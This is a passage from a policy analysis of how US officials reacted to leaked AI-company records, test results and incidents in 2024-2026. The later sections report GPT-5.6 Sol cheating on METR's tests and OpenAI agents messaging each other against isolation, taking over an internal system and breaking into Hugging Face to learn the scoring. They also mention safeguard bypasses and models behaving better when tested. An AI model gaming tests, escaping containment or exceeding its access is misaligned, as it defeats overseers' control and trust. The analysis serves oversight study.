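Vox published a second story on 22 May, this time based on hundreds of leaked documents. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and those papers gave the company almost unlimited power over former employees' shares. Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman had known after all. The suspicion is reasonable, but chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and his signature doesn't prove he had read or remembered the clause.

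The following day, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would stop enforcing the ban on criticism. The company backed down within six days, before any official is known to have intervened.

That summer OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the agreements had made staff give up their federal right to a reward for reporting wrongdoing, according to Finansavisen's *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024), which relays a Reuters report. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency, and in September 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements with a similar waiver. The SEC would not say whether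 it had received a complaint about OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether it opened an investigation.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave reporters the whistleblowers' letter, and by 15 July he had said publicly that OpenAI's policies seemed to discourage people from speaking up. His comment came at most 59 days after Vox's first story and appears to be the first response from a federal official.

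Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent their questions to OpenAI on 22 July. Whistleblower Network News connects their letter with both the SEC complaint and a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of a new model. In the text published by the Office of Sen. Schatz, the senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to give their workers a safe way to report concerns, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. In another letter that summer, Warren and Trahan (2024), both Massachusetts Democrats, cited the exit clauses directly.

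Grassley sent his own letter on 1 August, asking Altman to show that employees could now go to regulators without penalty. His staff had asked OpenAI twice in July for its past and current employment agreements, but the company had not supplied them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Grassley was in the minority party at the time and could not issue a subpoena, although a reporter had hundreds of documents of the kind he had requested.

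The highest confirmed step was the second, a letter. Grassley's whistleblower bill followed in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

California's SB 53 went further by barring developers of frontier models from using contracts to stop staff from reporting catastrophic dangers. The exit agreements probably strengthened the case for that provision, although nobody has shown that they caused it. In January, OpenAI (2026) also published a revised policy that protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety.

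The leak made an existing complaint easier to believe. The "Right to Warn" letter appeared 18 days after Vox's first story. Its signatories gave few specifics about dangerous technology, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out, but by then anyone could read the clause that had kept former employees quiet.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document for staff on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, to make up medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to Dawn's reprint of the Reuters report, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

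Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children a mistake, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. In a letter to the company, Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, found that explanation hard to accept because Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved the rules. The document is strong evidence of what Meta permitted, but it does not show how often a chatbot actually spoke to a child in this way.

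Congress was in its summer recess, but Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, responded the next day. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) announced that the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled the exploitation of children. A formal investigation was the third step on the scale.

Hawley's requests show how a leak makes it easier to ask for records. He knew the document's title, so he could demand every draft and version of it. He also asked for the incident logs and safety reviews that mentioned children, and for documents showing who had decided to change the rules and when. His letter gave Meta until 19 September and ordered it to preserve staff messages, including those on personal devices used for work. A company that ignores such a letter risks a subpoena.

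On 25 August, 11 days after the Reuters report, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and about a dozen other AI companies, citing the leaked rules and warning that they would hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children. Four days later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children and what they did to limit it. The companies were Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots. The Meta leak is unlikely to have been the only reason for the orders, since they covered so many other companies. The companies had to comply, but the orders fit the third step only loosely because the FTC used a power that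 lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

A lawsuit was probably one of those other reasons. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which came to more than 3,000 pages when his father printed them. They sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. The complaint quoted exchanges in which, they said, the chatbot had discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother and discussed methods of suicide with him.

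The family did not need an insider to break a confidentiality agreement and leak the chats, because ChatGPT users can read their own conversations. But the chats pointed to records that only OpenAI held. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, a court could ask what happened after each flag and whether any person saw it.

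OpenAI confirmed to NBC News that the excerpts were accurate, but said they lacked context. In a court filing that November, the company said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both sides could be right about what the chats contain. The excerpts show that ChatGPT gave certain answers, but not how typical those answers were. The conversations alone can't show whether they caused Adam's death.

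The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI on 5 September, ten days after the parents sued, and cited the death of a young Californian. They had unusual influence over OpenAI because they were reviewing its plan to change its corporate structure. On 16 September Adam's father testified before Hawley's subcommittee, alongside other parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots.

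On 13 October Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The signing reached the fifth step, binding law, 48 days after the lawsuit.

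State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Adam died, so Adam's conversations can't have started the bill, though they may have helped it through its last votes. An earlier case had helped prompt it. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024, and his mother sued Character Technologies that October, also quoting her son's chats. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill despite both sets of chat records and the bereaved parents' advocacy, saying that it might end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether.

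### The emails about monitoring at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported on emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

House Democrats took this up in a letter to Altman on 29 October, 30 days later. Constantin reports that they cited the newspaper's account and pointed out that OpenAI had written to Representative Greg Casar on 31 August without mentioning the warnings. Casar had already found that reply inadequate, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), but he probably could not have known that it omitted the warnings until the newspaper reported them.

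The October letter was mainly about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which had become public only the week before. The warnings in the emails were supporting evidence, and the lawmakers might not have written without the dismissals.

The exact wording of the executives' answer would matter to an investigator, because "move fast" might mean that they dismissed the warning, or that they accepted some extra monitoring but refused a delay. The lawmakers relied on a newspaper's description, but a committee would want the whole exchange, including what the executives did next. It would also want older complaints, since staff were raising concerns about OpenAI's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

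Some evidence suggests that the two employees were right. On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitoring systems flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than real life, because the engineers already know that something went wrong and roughly what to look for. Still, the result suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI more than a day's warning.

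The response to the emails stopped at the second step. Casar and his colleagues were in the minority and could not compel OpenAI to answer. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that their party gains subpoena power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

### Did officials respond to the documents or to the subject?

| Record | Who confirmed it | First known official response | Highest step reached |
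|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Altman, the next day | Grassley's comment, within 59 days | Letters (step 2) |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Meta, when Reuters asked | Hawley's letter, after 1 day | Formal investigation (step 3) |
| Adam Raine's chats, August 2025 | OpenAI, which said they lacked context | Two attorneys general's letter, after 10 days | Binding law (step 5), though the bill came first |
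| Emails about monitoring, September 2026 | The New York Times vouched for them | House Democrats' letter, after 30 days | Letter (step 2) |

Officials responded faster and went further when the records concerned children. Four cases are too few to prove much, and these differ in other ways. Hawley ran a subcommittee when the Meta rules leaked, while Grassley in 2024 and Casar in 2026 could only make requests. OpenAI may also have defused the scandal over its exit agreements by giving way so quickly, though Hawley opened an investigation into Meta even after it had removed the worst passages before Reuters published its story.

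The Meta document allows a fairer comparison because it covered several subjects. The passages about children, medical information and race came from the same company on the same day, and Meta confirmed the whole document, so the quality of the evidence can't explain any difference in how Hawley treated them. His letter was mostly about children. It asked for some records on medical advice and did not mention the racist arguments, except perhaps under "other harmful content". The subject clearly affected which parts of the document he acted on, though Hawley is one senator with a long-standing interest in children's safety, and another might have chosen differently.

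The document mattered too. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal had reported, after testing Meta's chatbots in hundreds of conversations, that they would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. Some officials complained to Meta, but no congressional investigation appears to have followed. Markey had also urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots before the rules leaked, and afterwards he only repeated the request. The leaked rules concerned the same subject, but they gave Hawley proof that Meta had approved the behaviour, so the company could no longer pass it off as a malfunction.

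Casar's letters are a small further hint that the subject matters. Twenty House Democrats signed the one about OpenAI's dismissed researchers. A month later, 37 signed a letter, which Hendrix and Jackson list, asking the government to investigate whether Google was pressuring schools to expose pupils to AI. But members were busy campaigning when the first letter went round, and dozens had signed his August letter about security incidents, which didn't involve children.

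This is partly discouraging for records about catastrophic risk. Such records may describe a disaster that has not happened, so no bereaved parent can testify. Officials also have weaker legal grounds, because no body of law covers these risks as thoroughly as existing law protects children and consumers.

Senator Hawley acted on the Meta rules without needing a victim. He quoted a hypothetical example from the document, in which a chatbot praises an eight-year-old's body. Anyone could see what was wrong with it without knowing how the software worked. A senator who doesn't know what a high test score means would find a table of scores much harder to understand than an exchange in which an employee says that nobody is watching a dangerous model and a manager replies that the launch date matters more.

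The emails about monitoring come close to that, but the response was still modest. Officials did not have the originals, and an election was five weeks away. Most people may also hear "inadequate monitoring" as a technical complaint, even when the system that needs monitoring can break into another company's computers.

In his letter, Hawley also asked whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards, a question that does not depend on children being involved. American law already forbids companies to deceive consumers, and officials could ask the same question of any AI company that assured the public it was monitoring its models closely while its own staff were warning executives that it was not.

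## Have AI test results moved governments?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release. A test report that another company had taken to the White House prompted the order. The other test results that led to government action that year also came from companies or official testers who chose to publish or share them, and most concerned cyber attacks. None of these results was leaked, so the cases are better evidence of how officials treat test results than of how they treat leaks.

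### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and the thousands of software flaws the model had found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published technical findings the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and most of them used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Withholding the model from other customers cost Anthropic money, which is evidence that it believed its results, although the publicity may have made up for some of the loss.

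The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

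AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

Three days after the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media. On a call that month, Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), traces his alarm partly to a White House briefing. Fourteen months earlier, Vance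 had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

Officials could soon check Anthropic's claims themselves. By 19 April the NSA was using the model, and its staff were reportedly impressed by how quickly it searched for security flaws.

At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials seem to have feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong hands, and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve new customers as well as the government. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*,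 2026).

The government worried about computing power because it wanted to keep using the model. That concern had little to do with danger, so test results can explain only part of the request. The request still counts as executive action, the fourth step on the scale, because officials intervened with a company over a specific model. But they had no specific legal authority to block access, and Anthropic could in theory have refused.

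### The executive order of June

By early May the White House was considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes this shift to Mythos, and the timing is consistent with that. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with officials on the new approach during the ten weeks before 30 June, so that work began about two weeks after the Mythos announcement.

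Not everyone in the administration was persuaded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", but that he did not think it was one if everyone used AI tools to improve their security. When Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the planned oversight to the approval of new drugs, allies of the administration complained that it would slow companies down. Trump cancelled the first signing for much the same reason, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

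The order he signed on 2 June was mild. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities within 60 days. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

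*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the order probably did not change how developers dealt with the government, because most large developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. But three of those agreements were only a month old and may have been a response to Mythos.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but had much stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

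On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security that it did not describe. About four hours later, it imposed export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using the models even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

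The measure was legally an export control, but it had the effect of the sixth and highest step because it kept a model off the market for almost three weeks. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

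The report was weak support for such a drastic measure. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but independent experts also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the administration, saying that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not "uniquely good".

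If weaker models on the market could do the same things, Amazon would probably have got its result whether or not Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, so the report should hardly have changed officials' minds on that question. The report showed that someone could get past the safeguards, but Anthropic had said at launch that this would probably happen.

Comments to Axios suggest that officials were reacting to more than the report. One official said that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic's attitude, as officials saw it, may also have mattered as much as the evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at the company, and said that officials would not have acted if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the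 problem as isolated.

Neither Axios nor Anthropic mentions any attempt by the government to repeat Amazon's test before acting. Yet before the launch, US officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

The controls ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers at CAISI had tested both the new safeguards and the ones Fable 5 had at launch. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

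### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI met similar treatment, although it was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" in the spring. This suggests that the order was not simply a result of hostility towards Anthropic. On 25 June news outlets reported that the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* recounts that Altman told his staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview.

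The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices reportedly made the decision because they were concerned about cyber attack and wanted time to finish building their testing framework. Hashim thinks it was good that the government acted at all, but he points out that it had no defined standard for what made a model safe to release. By 10 July the government had approved both companies' latest models for wide release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

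OpenAI's case weakens the explanation that officials acted out of hostility. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because officials who had just blocked one company's model would have found it awkward to approve its main rival's. The case also suggests that a test result can affect decisions about models other than the one tested, since after Mythos officials had reason to expect similar abilities in any new frontier model.

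### Biological weapons and the Illinois Senate

State legislatures usually cannot test frontier models themselves, so their members depend on what companies report. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, testified on Illinois Senate Bill 315 that three leading companies had found in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, hire outside auditors and report on their models' capacity for catastrophic harm. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 in May, according to Shaw Local.

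The companies would have found it hard to dismiss their own findings as scaremongering. In Shaw Local's account, opponents objected to the cost of audits, asked who would be qualified to do them and worried that the bill might one day cover smaller companies, but they did not dispute the evaluations.

The evaluations were still only one reason for the vote. The bill's sponsor had modelled it on laws in California and New York, and OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. OpenAI hoped that similar laws in several states would amount to a national standard. Amendments had also softened the bill by delaying its start from 2027 to 2028 and making clear that it created no civil liability.

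Wisor's summary also omits details that would affect how much weight it deserves. A company may report that its model "could" help because testers watched it solve a difficult problem, or because their tests were too limited to rule out the possibility. Both are good reasons for caution, but only the first is direct evidence of the ability.

### Have findings about deception had a similar effect?

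None of these interventions followed a finding that a model had deceived its testers or acted outside its developer's control. METR (2026) published a finding of this kind on 26 June, while the government was restricting GPT-5.6 over the risk of cyber attacks. A version called GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not measure its abilities reliably. Two weeks later, the government had approved the model for wide release.

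The reported reasons for the restrictions concerned cyber attacks, and the 2 June order directs agencies to assess only cyber abilities, though officials may have privately asked OpenAI about the cheating. When employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios in November about deceptive behaviour in unreleased models, senators responded only by commenting publicly.

One likely reason for the difference is that parts of government are already responsible for dealing with cyber attacks. The NSA protects classified systems, the Treasury is concerned with risks to banks, and hacking is a crime with or without AI. No agency has comparable responsibility for a model that misleads its developer. Officials may also have been more interested in cyber risks because the models that posed them were useful, as the NSA's use of Mythos suggests.

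Cyber abilities are also easier to demonstrate than deception. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said that private demonstrations of Mythos had scared him, but added that "we don't know what the answer is". A legislator can watch a model break into a server without knowing much about AI, but judging whether a model has deceived someone requires knowing what it was supposed to do and whether it might have made a mistake.

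The comparison is not entirely fair, because METR's finding was technical and had no obvious victim. A record of a model deliberately disabling its own monitoring might alarm officials more than cheating in a test does.

### How to read three successes in ten attempts

In AISI's test, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack. Ten attempts are too few to establish that a model succeeds 30% of the time, but an official who received a leaked page showing such a result might conclude that it does.

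Call the model's true success rate *p*. Over many sets of *n* attempts, the share of successes would vary around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). By a common convention, a value of *p* is compatible with the result if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations of it. Here that means every *p* for which

(0.3 − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/10.

Solving for *p* gives a range from about 11% to 60%, known as a 95% Wilson interval. More attempts would narrow it.

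| Successes | Attempts | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 30 | 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

The second row is also a real result. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That was double the earlier version's three, but if both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their scores would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", provided better evidence of improvement. The earlier version had failed to complete it, while the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

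The uncertainty matters less if the official only wants to know whether an attack is possible, since a single genuine success shows that it is. With an 11% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. In a real network, though, the early failures might alert the defenders.

### How testers' choices change a score

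METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored the model's cheating. Under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, when METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

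An official who saw only the lowest figure would think the model roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If she saw only the highest, she would think it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. To judge the model's abilities, it also looked at other scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI progress.

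A model's score also depends on how much effort testers put in. Besides using better prompts and tools, they can let the model work for longer. AISI limited each attempt at its simulated networks to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected a higher limit to produce better scores. A low score in a leaked file may therefore mean only that the testers stopped the model early.

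The official also needs to know whether the safeguards were on during the test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had filters that blocked many requests about cyberattacks. A test with the filters off measures what the model could do for someone who stole it or got past the filters, while a test with them on better indicates what an ordinary customer could do. Someone who wanted to alarm officials could leak only the unfiltered result, and a company that wanted to reassure them could share only the filtered one.

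A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's cars did, which researchers discovered by testing them on the road. This is a bigger problem for reassuring results than for alarming ones. A model that detects a test can avoid misbehaving or perform below its ability, but unless it cheats, it can't take over a simulated network without the skill to do so.

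### When a government repeats the test

A government tester with access to the model can settle many of these doubts. It can run a hundred attempts instead of ten, raise the token budget, and compare results with the safeguards on and off. It can also read the full record of each attempt to look for cheating. Officials then know the test conditions without relying on the company's description.

Repeating a test helps less when the model recognises it, because the model may behave well every time. Testers have to make the conditions more realistic. US intelligence agencies partly did this by working with Anthropic to test Mythos on real classified systems, although looking for flaws on request still differs from ordinary use.

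That exercise also showed a disadvantage of secret tests, because the public can't check which of two very different accounts of the result is more accurate. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the information to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports both accounts. Warner used the test to argue for mandatory evaluations before release, according to The Next Web (2026).

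The administration also made other results harder to check. In June officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, sent a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

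The government's ability to repeat tests was also in doubt. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, noted that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the new classified test.

The White House finished its testing framework by the start of August but had not published it by mid-September, so outsiders did not know what standard a model had to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or name the models reviewed. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model from Altman, who told Axios in September and called the process "productive".

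## What did officials do with the 2026 incident records?

Test results alarmed the White House in the spring of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. By the start of October, members of Congress from both parties had asked OpenAI for records of the breach, and Alabama and California had issued subpoenas.

### From the first disclosure to OpenAI's report

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had got into its systems. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it told the public a day later.

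OpenAI's first disclosure left out a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July, executives at other AI companies were calling for more detail, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also got into accounts on other companies' services.

Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July, including lines of code and evidence from its systems. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the account, told Fortune that the agent had behaved rather cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things". As the victim, Hugging Face had little reason to make excuses for the intruder, so his statement supports OpenAI's claim that its models meant no harm better than anything OpenAI could have published itself.

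OpenAI's report followed on 26 August. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's account, with no code and none of the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. But OpenAI disclosed that its staff had noticed something wrong three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents | Did not understand the implications, according to OpenAI |
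| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over an internal system | Took the system offline and added restrictions, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI | Connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios reported that OpenAI also admitted its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. If so, securing one test would not be enough to fix the problem.

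### What METR and Redwood could establish

METR and Redwood Research published their review on the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The reviewers also concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Earlier that month, House Democrats had given the usual explanation, that the agents were searching for the answers.

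OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. After the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. The formal scope of the review ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed on seven questions, none of which covered when OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another breach. The reviewers did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not question the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

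The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, most of them far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse them. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to catch, and the reviewers expected that others remained. Some of the records were also unreliable. These problems affect the account of why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did more than the number of messages, which mostly required counting.

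According to The Decoder, METR thinks that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard, the August review was a quick first look.

### What officials asked for before Coxon resigned

Officials acted without waiting for either report. Representatives Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter dated 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to the company, relying partly on news reports because OpenAI had published so little. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

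The most detailed request came on 10 August from Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats. In their letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), they asked OpenAI to release the incident logs publicly and answer 23 questions by 24 August. Earlier disclosures allowed them to ask specific questions. For example, OpenAI had mentioned "a few accounts" on other services, so they asked which services and what had happened there. Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, so they asked for a description of each case.

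Casar sent similar questions to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real systems during testing, and wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson about having AI companies' chief executives testify. The Next Web found no sign that Johnson had changed his mind about light regulation.

Alabama's attorney general went further, sending OpenAI a subpoena in the week of 24 August, shortly before the two reports came out, as part of an investigation into the breach. This brought the official response to the third step on the scale, a formal investigation, about five weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure and two weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

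OpenAI answered Casar on 31 August, a week late. It referred him to a conference talk its staff had given, its own statement, the METR and Redwood review, and reports by Hugging Face and a software supplier. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs. Mother Jones reported that the company had provided some of the logs, but Casar had read the reply, so his account is probably more accurate.

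He listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open, including how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, whether it had told law enforcement about the breach, and what had happened to the passwords and data that the agents took. Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions either, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

One of the lawmakers' August questions was whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it that such an incident might happen. They could not have known that OpenAI's August reply was incomplete without the two employees' emails about poor monitoring. Constantin reports that their letter of 29 October asked the company 11 more sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. A leaked record can therefore help officials check what a company has already told them, even when it reveals little about the technology.

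### The senators' letters of September

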